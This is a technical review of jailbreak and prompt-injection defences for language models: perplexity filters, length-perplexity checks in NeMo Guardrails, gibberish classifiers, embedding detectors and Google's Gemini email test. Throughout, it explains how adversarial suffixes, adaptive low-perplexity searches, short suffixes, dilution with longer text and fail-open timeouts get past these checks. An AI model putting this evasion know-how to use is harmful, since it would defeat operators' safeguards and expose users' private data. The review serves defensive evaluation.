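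| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, but the models are old, and the success rate of below 4% in the paper's abstract excludes GPT-3.5. In one GPT-3.5 failure, the filter deleted all but two ordinary words of the suffix, and those were enough to make the model comply. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's poor safety training. GPT-3.5 complied with 2.7% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, but that explains only a small part of the 16.9%.

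Overall, the filter removed the whole suffix and left the original request in 76.4% of cases. Rejecting the whole prompt whenever the filter finds part of a suffix would have stopped the attack with the two leftover words, but a false positive would then block the user's entire prompt instead of removing one sentence. Deleting text, however, may leave honest users with an answer to a question they didn't quite ask, without knowing why. If an operator chooses deletion, the application should tell the user what it removed.

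The filter also worked fairly well against two techniques that repeat parts of the prompt to get suffixes past perplexity thresholds. On a sample of 50 requests to GPT-3.5, it reduced their success rates from 80% and 78% to 18% and 16%. But neither technique was designed to get past this filter, and the suffixes in the main test came from AmpleGCG and its newer version, which had also supplied part of the training data. The results therefore show that the filter recognises more suffixes of a kind it was trained on, but give little idea of how well it would work against a new search method or an adaptive attack.

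To measure how much the filter harms normal use, Khachaturov and Mullins ran standard language-model tests with and without it. On two tests where the model writes an answer, scores changed by between −1.5% and +0.8%. On three multiple-choice tests, each run with two open models, scores fell in every case. The drop was at most 0.3% on a set of science questions. It was 3.0% and 3.4% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text, and 3.9% and 5.1% on WinoGrande, where it works out what an ambiguous word refers to.

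Khachaturov and Mullins attribute most of the changes to randomness in the models' output and noise in the data. That is plausible for the written answers, but it doesn't explain the larger drops well. Those were in multiple-choice tests, where the software compares fixed probabilities and the model writes nothing. HellaSwag also has about 10,000 questions, so a 3% drop there is unlikely to be due to chance. The filter may have mistaken unfinished sentences for suffixes, since both tests contain many unfinished sentences. People often paste fragments into chatbots too, so an operator should include some when testing such a filter.

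### Running cost

Protect AI reports that the gibberish scanner takes an average of 91.74 milliseconds on an input of length 248, using one type of Amazon server. Converting the classifier to ONNX, a format that often runs faster, reduces this to 79.40 milliseconds. TokenLimit averaged 0.31 milliseconds, about 300 times less, but the ratio is only approximate because the text and server were different. The change of server couldn't explain most of the gap, because the classifier has to run the text through millions of parameters.

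The stated length of the test text may also be wrong. The throughput in Protect AI's table equals 657 divided by the average time, both with and without ONNX, so the text was probably 657 characters long, or about 160 tokens. If so, a full 512-token piece would take longer than 92 milliseconds, and a 4,096-token prompt, split into at least eight pieces, could take two seconds or more on this server. For prompts of that length, an operator would want a faster server or one with a graphics processor.

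The scanner costs very little to run on short prompts. Each check takes 92 milliseconds, so one server can check about 940,000 prompts a day. If the server rents for $0.25 an hour, a million checks cost about $6.40. In the earlier support chatbot example, a brief refusal from Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 2.5 cents, so the scanner covers the server's rent if it blocks about 260 nonsense prompts in every million. False positives are likely to be a bigger problem than the rent, because even a 1% rate would mean thousands of wrongly rejected prompts a day.

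The two models in Khachaturov and Mullins's filter have 387 million parameters in total, almost six times as many as Jindal's classifier, and take up 1.7 gigabytes of GPU memory. The filter is still small compared with the model it protects, and Khachaturov and Mullins describe the delay it adds as negligible, though they give no time in milliseconds.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that planted text can overload guards that are themselves LLMs, making them generate 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. A classifier that only assigns labels can't be made to generate extra tokens, so limiting the prompt's length also limits the computation needed to check it.

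## The 2023 test of perplexity filters against optimised suffixes

Khachaturov and Mullins needed hundreds of thousands of example suffixes to train their filter, but a perplexity filter needs no examples because any language model can measure how improbable a text is. Later papers often cite *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Neel Jain and colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University, as the origin of this defence. But Alon and Kamfonas (2023) proposed the same idea at about the same time in *Detecting Language Model Attacks*.

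Jain and colleagues built simple language-model versions of standard kinds of defence from image recognition and tested how well they worked, including against an attacker who knows about them. They weren't trying to invent a strong defence.

### Two ways to apply a threshold

The experiment used each model to measure the perplexity of its own input. A model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt, so an operator who runs the model gets them with almost no extra computation. An operator who buys access from a provider will usually have to run a second, smaller model to measure perplexity.

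The whole-prompt filter flags a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeds a threshold. The windowed filter splits the prompt into ten-token windows and flags it if any window's perplexity exceeds a separate threshold.

Windows reduce the dilution of a short suffix by the text around it. Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

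(20^100 × 5,000^20)^(1/120) ≈ 50.

Many harmless prompts have a perplexity above 50, so a threshold low enough to catch an attack prompt that scores 50 would also reject many honest users. A window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, which is easy to detect. Putting 1,000 tokens of prose before the suffix lowers the overall perplexity to about 22, but the window's perplexity stays at 5,000.

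A suffix shorter than the window can be harder to detect because the surrounding prose lowers the window's perplexity. Five suffix tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and five prose tokens with a perplexity of 20 give a combined perplexity of √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. A ten-token suffix split evenly between two non-overlapping windows gives the same result in each. Shorter windows would catch more of these cases, but they would also flag unusual surnames. Jain and colleagues tried windows of 2 to 20 tokens and found that 10 worked best on average.

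Both thresholds came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. The whole-prompt filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in the set, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any window. Neither filter can therefore flag an AdvBench request that has no suffix. This is reasonable because the filters only have to detect suffixes, and the model's own training should make it refuse the request. But AdvBench requests are mostly short commands in plain English, so they are a poor guide to what honest users write.

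### Results for ordinary suffixes

The search had optimised the 20-token suffixes against two models, Vicuna and Guanaco. Jain and colleagues tried the suffixes on five small open models from 2023. They also ran both filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set for comparing chat models.

| Model | Attacks that worked without a filter | Attacks that passed the whole-prompt / windowed filter | Harmless prompts flagged by the whole-prompt / windowed filter |
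|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% / 0% | 11.1% / 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 0% / 0% | 2.7% / 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% / 0% | 5.7% / 16.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% / 0% | 4.3% / 2.5% |
| MPT-7B | 12% | 0% / 0% | 7.6% / 7.1% |

Both filters caught practically everything. The whole-prompt filter probably did this well because AdvBench requests are short. Shortening the request in the earlier example from 100 tokens to 20 raises the prompt's perplexity from 50 to 316. The test therefore shows little about how well the whole-prompt filter would catch a suffix at the end of a long document, where the filter should be weakest.

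How much the filters protect a model depends on how often it complies without a suffix, because an attacker can always send the bare request. Vicuna complied with about 5% of bare requests and Guanaco with 31%, so for these models a filter that catches every suffix removes most of what the attacker had gained. Falcon complied with 78% of bare requests, more than with the suffix, so even a perfect filter would not protect a model like it. A filter would have added little protection for ChatGLM and MPT in this test, because suffixes optimised against other models rarely worked on them.

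### When the attacker knows about the filter

These suffixes came from a search that did not account for readability. In the adaptive test, Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the filter and changed the search so that it also rewarded low perplexity. They tried several weightings of low perplexity against the search's original objective on 100 AdvBench requests.

With a small weight on perplexity, the new suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the 20-token suffixes were about as effective as no suffix. With more weight on perplexity, they did worse than the bare request.

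Shorter suffixes were harder to detect, as expected from the arithmetic of windows. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often an attack would both pass the filter and work, assuming the two are independent.

| Suffix length | Worked without a filter | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

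(The paper gives both 20% and 17% for 20-token suffixes. The difference is too small to matter.)

The best of these, the ten-token suffix, would succeed about 17% of the time. Requests without a suffix always pass the filter, and they succeeded 18% of the time on average for Vicuna and Guanaco. If the success rates in the table cover the same two models, an attacker with full knowledge of the windowed filter would have done no better than one who used no suffix. That's a good result for such a simple check. The filter could do somewhat worse than this estimate suggests, because the suffixes that passed may have been the ones that worked, but a ten-token suffix could still succeed at most 32% of the time.

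The result holds only for the attacker's computing budget of 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models, which was the same as in the original GCG experiments. Jain and colleagues point out that crafting one string can take hours, even on several graphics cards. But if an evaluation covers about 100 tokens, the whole budget is about 51 million tokens, which would cost less than $8 at Mistral Small 4's input price. An attacker who expects to reuse a suffix many times could afford a hundred times as much computation, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

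In another respect, the test was harder on the filter than real attacks would be. An operator can keep the threshold and the measuring model secret, so the attacker must guess both. Jain and colleagues think such secrecy is the more realistic case. But it probably helps less against readable suffixes, because ordinary English has low perplexity under most language models.

### One harmless prompt in ten

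The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of the AlpacaEval prompts across the five models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues round these figures to about one in ten and say that dropping that many harmless prompts is untenable.

The windowed filter blocked 80% of adaptive attacks and flagged an average of 8.9% of harmless prompts. The whole-prompt filter flagged only 6.3%, but it missed nearly every adaptive suffix. Alon and Kamfonas describe the same experiment but put the average false positive rate at roughly 7%. That doesn't really conflict with these figures, since it lies between the two averages. But they give it right after the 80% figure, so a reader could easily conclude that one filter achieved both.

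A later measurement was slightly higher. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.88 for a perplexity filter on harmless prompts, so the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of them. Some of these prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the two results aren't fully independent. On the same prompts, Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, wrongly flagged only 2%.

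Results varied widely around the average, depending on the model. The windowed filter flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when Guanaco measured the perplexity and 2.5% when ChatGLM did, although it caught every ordinary suffix in both cases. The thresholds may be part of the reason. Each depends on the single AdvBench request with the highest perplexity under the measuring model, so one odd request can make a filter much more lenient. This could also explain why the windowed filter flagged fewer harmless prompts than the whole-prompt filter for ChatGLM and MPT, even though it checks every part of the text.

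Researchers have kept using this rule. For example, *HSF* (2024), a paper on a different defence, compares its method with a perplexity filter whose threshold is the highest perplexity in AdvBench. An operator has no reason to copy this rule. It makes more sense to choose a threshold that flags an acceptable share of the service's own harmless prompts.

This doesn't have to reduce detection of ordinary suffixes much, because most of them have far higher perplexity than normal text. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), where the defence has to keep a model from writing the word "purple", the threshold was the highest perplexity among natural prompts. The filter therefore flagged none of those prompts, and it still caught every prompt with an ordinary adversarial suffix. A service with more varied traffic would need a higher threshold to flag as few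 natural prompts, which might let some suffixes through.

Long prompts raise the windowed filter's false positive rate, just as they do for a gibberish classifier that checks each sentence. If a typical AlpacaEval prompt fills four windows, a false positive rate of 8.9% per prompt means about 2.3% per window. A 1,000-token document has 100 windows and would then have about a 90% chance of a false alarm. The true figure is probably lower, because strange passages tend to cluster in certain texts, but a threshold that suits short questions clearly doesn't suit long documents. (NVIDIA later built a filter that combines perplexity with length.)

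Subject matter has a similar effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The filter would therefore flag a programmer's prompts far more often than requests for recipes.

### What to do with the flagged prompts

In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, a filter that caught all 100 would also flag about 89,000 harmless prompts at the average false positive rate of 8.9%. Only about one in 900 flagged prompts would be an attack.

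A better threshold helps but doesn't solve the problem. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the filter would flag 5,000 harmless prompts, and about 2% of all flagged prompts would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. The experiment's percentages are consistent with a set of 805 harmless prompts, which is far too few to measure such a low rate. An operator would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than 0.01%.

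Rejecting every flagged prompt is therefore a bad idea for most services. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence, and they tested a suitable one. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the suffix. This cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, roughly the rates for requests without a suffix.

Rewriting every prompt made the models' answers about 10% worse. If the operator rewrites only the 9% of prompts that the filter flags, the average loss should be about 1%, assuming that rewriting harms the answers to flagged prompts no more than others. The loss may be larger, since a paraphrase can easily damage the code or formulas that triggered the filter. The test also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, so it didn't measure the effect on long prompts. Rewriting 100,000 prompts of 100 tokens each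 would cost about $240 even at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, and a much cheaper model could do the job. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the rewriting model can get around this defence too, but few attackers would have that access to a commercial service.

They also suggest using the flags to find malicious users. One flag means very little, because at a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, an honest user who sends 20 prompts has about an 85% chance of being flagged at least once. An account with 40 flags in 50 prompts is more suspicious, because an average honest user would have four or five. But a programmer who pastes in error messages all day might also have 40, so someone should look at the prompts before blocking the account.

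### Why text is harder to optimise than images

Attackers have so far beaten the many methods proposed for detecting manipulated images, even without access to the detector's internals. Jain and colleagues were surprised that filtering worked much better for text. They attribute this to the difference between pixels and tokens, but leave open whether the advantage will last.

An attacker can change an image's pixels slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and sometimes a single gradient calculation is enough for a successful attack. An image's many pixels also leave plenty of room to satisfy a second goal at the same time, such as fooling a detector. GCG has to replace whole tokens, because they can't be changed slightly, and test many candidates at every step. Jain and colleagues estimate that such attacks take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images.

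Allowing a longer suffix doesn't necessarily help the attacker. The search has more positions to change, but there are so many more possible strings that a fixed amount of computation covers a smaller share of them. Jain and colleagues conclude that a text filter can be useful even if it can be beaten, as long as it makes the search require too much computation. They also argue that robustness against an attacker who knows everything is too high a standard. Someone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and then doesn't need a suffix.

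That last point applies only to attacks on the model whose weights the attacker has. Zou and colleagues had already optimised suffixes on open models and used them against commercial ones. Jain and colleagues left open whether suffixes that evade a filter would also work on other models.

The argument about cost also has a weakness. Readable suffixes are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, but there are still a great many of them. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to about 20 plausible choices for each token, which gives roughly 10^26 readable strings of 20 tokens. Some of them may well work as attacks. In the adaptive test, GCG with an added reward for readability couldn't find them within the budget, but a better search method might. Jain and colleagues acknowledged this and called developing better search methods the most important open question.

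### Later tests

*AutoDAN* (October 2023) reported readable suffixes for which a filter would have to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. This result contradicts the adaptive test fairly directly, because it involves the same kind of filter and an automated search.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* supports the same conclusion. The filter it tested perfectly recognised ordinary suffixes but failed once the search for suffixes took perplexity into account. The new suffixes brought the perplexity of the prompts well below that of natural ones. The attack only had to make the model write one forbidden word, "purple". That is probably easier than making it comply with a harmful request, so the search probably had more freedom to produce predictable text. The paper is therefore weaker evidence about real jailbreaks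 than about the filter itself. An operator could also flag prompts with suspiciously low perplexity, but an attacker who can push perplexity that low can presumably stop at a normal value.

The finding about ordinary suffixes has held up much better. *LatentBreak* (2025) tests a filter with a ten-token window that moves through the prompt, so a ten-token suffix can't be split across a boundary. On the open models in the test, the filter reduced the success of GCG and three other known attacks to nearly zero. Attackers who copy a published suffix, or run the original search unchanged, are therefore still easy to catch. Later tests with adaptive attackers also covered a filter based on short word sequences, which its designers set to pass 99.9% of real text.

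Some jailbreaks don't have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their proposal wouldn't apply to attacks as fluent as human writing. The audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports 3,000 trials with fluent jailbreaks in which a perplexity detector raised no alarm at any of five thresholds. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them (11.5%). The audit treats the detector's failure as a mistake in how people deploy it, not in its design, since it was built for a different kind of attack. An operator who expects mostly fluent jailbreaks would get false alarms from such a filter and almost no protection.

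## NVIDIA's filter combining length and perplexity

A short harmless message can have a higher perplexity than a prompt with an adversarial suffix, because a language model has little earlier text to predict it from. Alon and Kamfonas found harmless prompts with about ten times the perplexity of attack prompts, and many of these harmless prompts were very short. Their calculation gave no result for one-word messages such as "thanks" or "continue". They concluded that filtering on perplexity alone would reject too many honest users, so they trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

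NVIDIA's filter also combines length and perplexity, but in a way that catches a different kind of attack.

### A classifier with two inputs

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG against Vicuna for 67 harmful requests and saved 20 suffixes for each, which took 50 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200. The data also included 79 human-written GPT-4 jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts, such as reading questions, general instructions, conversations with GPT-4 and Python programming tasks.

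Considering length helps because ordinary text dilutes a suffix more in a long prompt than in a short one. In the earlier example, the same suffix raised the overall perplexity to 316 with a 20-token request but only to 50 with a 100-token one. A single threshold low enough to catch both would reject many short harmless prompts. A classifier that also uses length can apply a high threshold to short prompts and a lower one to long prompts.

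Alon and Kamfonas used LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. They used the F2 score to compare it with plain thresholds. F2 is a variant of F1 in which one missed attack counts as much as four false alarms.

| Filter | F2 on all attacks | F2 without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
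| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about one of roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, while the threshold of 400 wrongly flagged about 250, or 1%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test. These jailbreaks have the perplexity and length of ordinary text, so more training examples probably wouldn't have helped much.

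The result for GCG prompts may be too optimistic. Suffixes from the same search are probably similar, and the classifier was trained on some and tested on others unless the train-test split kept them together. Alon and Kamfonas expected a search that rewards readability to produce suffixes with lower perplexity, but they didn't test the classifier on such suffixes.

### The two checks in NeMo Guardrails

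NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks before and after a language model. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two checks that use perplexity. The first computes

score = length of the prompt / perplexity of the prompt

and flags the prompt if the score is above 89.79. The second measures the perplexity of the prompt's opening and closing words separately, and flags the prompt if either value is above 1,845.65. Both use gpt2-large, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

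NVIDIA doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably characters, because the function in the code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, takes the prompt as a string, and Python normally measures a string's length in characters. The opening and closing excerpts are probably about 20 words each, because the second check applies only to prompts of more than 20 words. That check counts anything between spaces as a word.

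The code computes perplexity with a sliding window because gpt2-large can process only 1,024 tokens at once. It still produces one average for the whole text, whereas the windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged a prompt if any single window had high perplexity.

The first check divides length by perplexity, so it flags long prompts with low perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier instead flagged prompts whose perplexity was unusually high for their length. The following examples use invented but plausible numbers.

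| Text | Characters | Perplexity | Length / perplexity | Higher perplexity of the two ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 80 | 40 | 2 | Not measured | Passes |
| Short request with a random-looking suffix | 200 | 1,500 | 0.13 | 5,000 | Second check flags it |
| Long role-play jailbreak | 2,700 | 20 | 135 | 60 | First check flags it |
| The same jailbreak, shortened | 1,200 | 20 | 60 | 60 | Passes |
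| Job application letter | 1,800 | 20 | 90 | 60 | First check flags it |

A suffix of random fragments raises the perplexity and so lowers the first score, so only the second check can catch it. A fluent jailbreak gets past the second check, but the first can catch it if it is long enough. NVIDIA introduces both checks by explaining that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity. That is true of attempts with random suffixes, but the first check works only if some jailbreaks have low perplexity.

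In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 defences, including the whole-prompt filter of Jain and colleagues, using GPT-2 to measure perplexity. On one dataset with many role-playing jailbreaks, the filter caught only about one of 376 malicious prompts. It also flagged about 15% of the 10,327 harmless prompts, roughly 50 times the rate for malicious ones. Part of the reason may be that role-playing jailbreaks tend to be long, while many harmless questions are short and therefore have higher perplexity.

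### Honest documents

The first check is effectively a length limit that becomes stricter as the text becomes more predictable:

maximum length = 89.79 × perplexity.

NVIDIA's check allows about 1,800 characters, or 340 English words, at a perplexity of 20, and only about 900 characters at a perplexity of 10. LLM Guard's TokenLimit scanner, at its example limit of 4,096 tokens, allows about 16,400 characters of English. A text of that length would pass NVIDIA's check only with a perplexity of at least 182, which is far higher than normal for long prose. A service that lets people paste in contracts or articles can't use this check at the default threshold.

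The filter may be especially likely to flag contracts wrongly because their standard clauses are easy to predict. Repetition also lowers perplexity, so a long log file with nearly identical lines could get a very high score.

NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, the instructions that tell a model what role to play and how to behave. The overlap isn't surprising, since many jailbreaks also assign the model a role, but developers and experienced users write such instructions for legitimate reasons.

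NVIDIA considers the check generally safe for simple question answering and for applications that retrieve documents to help answer questions. This is reasonable if the check covers only the user's question, but if it also covers several retrieved pages, it will flag a large share of requests.

NVIDIA warns that both checks produce significantly more false positives on code and on text in other languages. Unfamiliar text has higher perplexity, which explains the false positives on the second check but should lower the score on the first. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 often splits characters from other scripts into several bytes. The later bytes of a character are easier to predict than the first, so the average perplexity can be low even for a language that was rare in the model's training data. Code has long runs of spaces, which are also easy to predict.

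Languages written without spaces have the opposite problem with the second check. A whole paragraph of Chinese or Thai may count as one word, and the check then skips it.

### How NVIDIA chose the thresholds

NVIDIA took both jailbreaks and harmless prompts from several datasets, including AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. It added another 1,000 harmless prompts from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions written by people.

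| Length / perplexity | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of prompts score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75% of prompts score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The default threshold is the mean score of the jailbreaks. A few very high scores pull this mean far above the median, so the check detects only 31.19% of the jailbreaks. It also flags 7.44% of the harmless prompts. In the earlier example of a million prompts with 100 attacks, it would catch about 31 attacks and flag about 74,000 harmless prompts.

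The mean is an arbitrary threshold, but other thresholds aren't much better. Lowering the threshold to 47.32 would catch half the jailbreaks and flag between 7.44% and 25% of harmless prompts. Raising it enough to eliminate all false positives would miss every jailbreak, because the highest score in the data belongs to a harmless prompt.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of attacks. If many of the jailbreaks were short AdvBench requests, which a check for long prompts cannot catch, the check may catch more than 31% of long role-play jailbreaks.

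NVIDIA reports much better figures for the second check, which detects 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of the harmless prompts. But the threshold of 1,845.65 is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the check was guaranteed to catch 49 of them. For new attacks of exactly the same kind, the expected detection rate is 49/51, or about 96%. The rate could be much lower for suffixes from a different search.

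The 0.04% false-positive rate is more informative, because NVIDIA didn't use the harmless prompts to set this threshold. If there were about 11,000 harmless prompts, which is plausible given the size of ToxicChat, the check flagged four or five, and the true rate could be as high as 0.1%. The 20-word minimum probably helps a lot, because it exempts the short harmless prompts that have very high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas solved the same problem by including length.

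At these rates, if all 100 attacks in the million prompts used suffixes, the second check would catch about 96 and flag about 400 harmless prompts. Roughly one flag in five would be an attack, compared with one in 900 for the 2023 filters.

An operator who mainly wants to stop suffixes can almost disable the first check by setting its threshold to, say, 10,000. This would remove nearly all the false positives that NVIDIA measured and leave the second check unchanged.

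The second check misses nonsense in the middle of a long prompt because neither excerpt includes it, although Khachaturov and Mullins found that suffixes rarely appear there. Short suffixes are probably a bigger problem. If a 25-token closing excerpt contains 20 suffix tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 and five prose tokens with a perplexity of 20, its overall perplexity is about 2,900 and the check flags it. With 10 suffix tokens and 15 prose tokens, the perplexity drops to about 240, far below the threshold. In the adaptive test by Jain and colleagues, 10-token suffixes were also the most successful.

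### Delay and outages

NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the checks as a cheap and fast alternative to asking an LLM whether each prompt is safe. In its example, the checks block a prompt that has a suffix without calling an LLM. The user gets only a generic refusal. Someone whose cover letter fails the first check would see the same message and not know that shortening the letter might help.

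Zizzo and colleagues used Vicuna-13b to test an LLM check modelled on NVIDIA's. It caught 85% of malicious prompts in their main test but also flagged about 36% of harmless ones. A current model would probably do better, though at a higher price than a perplexity check.

The perplexity checks are fast only on a GPU. NVIDIA timed them on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. When run as a separate server, as NVIDIA recommends for production, the checks took an average of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and 2,057 milliseconds on a CPU. The code uses the CPU unless the operator changes a setting, which adds a noticeable delay of about two seconds before the model starts to answer.

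If the server fails or takes too long to respond, the library lets the request through. It logs the failure but returns no error to the application, so the filter can stop working without anyone noticing. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the server and to add other checks that don't depend on an external service.

Letting requests through when the filter fails makes sense for a filter that catches only some attacks anyway. Blocking them all would be safer against jailbreaks, but it would take the whole service down. However, letting requests through means that heavy traffic could cause prompts to bypass the filter. At two seconds per prompt, a server that handles one prompt at a time can check only about 29 a minute, and further requests may time out and pass unchecked. A token limit in front of the filter would reduce this risk.

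### The embedding-based detector

NVIDIA's library also includes a newer detector that doesn't use perplexity. Galinkin and Sablotny built it at NVIDIA and describe it in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024). An existing model turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that roughly represents its meaning. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then uses the embedding to label the prompt as a jailbreak or not. The embedding model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so long prompts are less of a problem than for LLM Guard's gibberish classifier, which can process only 512.

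Galinkin and Sablotny had 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, and used 80% for training. They compared the detector with several others, including PromptGuard, a public classifier from Meta.

| Test data | NVIDIA's detector: jailbreaks missed / harmless prompts flagged | PromptGuard: jailbreaks missed / harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining 20% of their data | 21.9% / 0.9% | 12.2% / 19.7% |
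| ToxicChat | 81.3% / 0.2% | 18.7% / 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% / 0.4% | 4.5% / 50.7% |

JailbreakHub contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts from places such as Reddit and Discord, and Galinkin and Sablotny consider it the most realistic of the three. The detector's result there is probably too good, because the detector may have been trained on many of the same prompts. The published error rates and F1 scores are consistent with a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, and the model card for the detector, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists a training set with exactly these numbers under a different name. The paper describes the training data differently, but in that description too, the largest part came from the research team behind JailbreakHub.

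The model card also states that false positives and missed attacks each make up less than 1% of evaluated examples. The detector missed 29 jailbreaks, which is 0.5% of all the prompts in these sets, but an operator needs the miss rate among jailbreaks, which is 4.4%.

The detector missed about four in five jailbreaks on ToxicChat, which is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar prompts. A version with a different embedding model missed only 29.7%, but it flagged 4.6% of harmless prompts on ToxicChat and 14.3% on JailbreakHub.

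Galinkin and Sablotny did not compare the detector with NVIDIA's perplexity checks, and only a rough comparison is possible because ToxicChat was one part of the data for those checks. The detector caught 18.7% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat and flagged 0.24% of the harmless prompts, while the length check caught 31.19% and flagged 7.44% on NVIDIA's mixed data. In the example of a million prompts, the detector would flag about 2,400 harmless ones instead of 74,000, which for most services is worth missing a few more attacks.

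The detector is less clearly a replacement for the second check, because the paper's training data apparently contained no GCG suffixes and its machine-generated jailbreaks came from two methods that write readable text. NVIDIA's current documentation presents both the detector and the perplexity checks without recommending one over the other. It seems most sensible to use the detector for fluent jailbreaks and the second check for suffixes, with the first check's threshold set high enough that it rarely applies. One of the library's two engines, IORails, supports only the detector, so an operator who wants both has to use the other engine, LLMRails.

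## Google's test of a perplexity filter on emails read by Gemini

The filters in the last two sections mainly check what a user types. An assistant that reads email also takes in text from strangers, who can hide instructions in their messages. If the user asks for a summary, the assistant may follow those instructions instead and, for example, send private information to the attacker. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because current models don't reliably distinguish instructions from material they are only supposed to read.

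*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, May 2025) reports a test of a perplexity filter against such attacks. In the email scenario, Gemini can retrieve and send emails, and the earlier conversation contains the user's passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the correct passport number to the attacker's address. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the attacker's email has to work on many different users.

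### Measuring only the email

The filter measures only the retrieved email. A user's typing errors in the rest of the prompt therefore can't trigger it, and there is less ordinary text to dilute the gibberish. Suppose 40 tokens of a 200-token email are random text with a perplexity of 5,000, and all other text has a perplexity of 20. The email then has a perplexity of about 60. A complete prompt of 3,000 tokens containing that email would have a perplexity of about 21.5, which is hard to distinguish from normal text.

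But the attacker can dilute the nonsense again by making the email longer, so Google's researchers also tried a windowed filter like the one in the 2023 test. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, compared with 10 in that test.

(The description of the method has a small error. It has the filter reject an email whose log-likelihood is above the threshold, but improbable text has a low log-likelihood. The researchers presumably used the negative of this value, which rises with perplexity.)

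The researchers set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate on harmless emails. The harmless set had 1,000 spam emails without injections. They combined each email with ten different prompts, for a total of 10,000 summaries, but a filter that measures only the email gives the same result all ten times, so this filter was tested on at most 1,000 harmless emails.

### Detection by type of attack

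Three automated methods generated the malicious emails. Beam Search starts with a plain request for the private information and adds random tokens, keeping those that make the model more likely to comply. It resembles GCG but doesn't need gradients, and it found transferable attacks more efficiently in early tests. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes the instructions and another suggests improvements. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also uses a language model to write and revise the attack, but needs only the target's replies, not its probabilities.

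| Source of the attack | Typical text | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | A readable request followed by random fragments | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor-Critic | Ordinary sentences | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Ordinary sentences | 0% | 0% |

These detection rates are for a false positive rate of 1%, although a more detailed table in the same document gives 0% for Flash. The attacks differ because Actor-Critic and TAP use a language model, which writes by choosing probable tokens and so produces text with low perplexity, whereas Beam Search chooses tokens only for their effect on the target.

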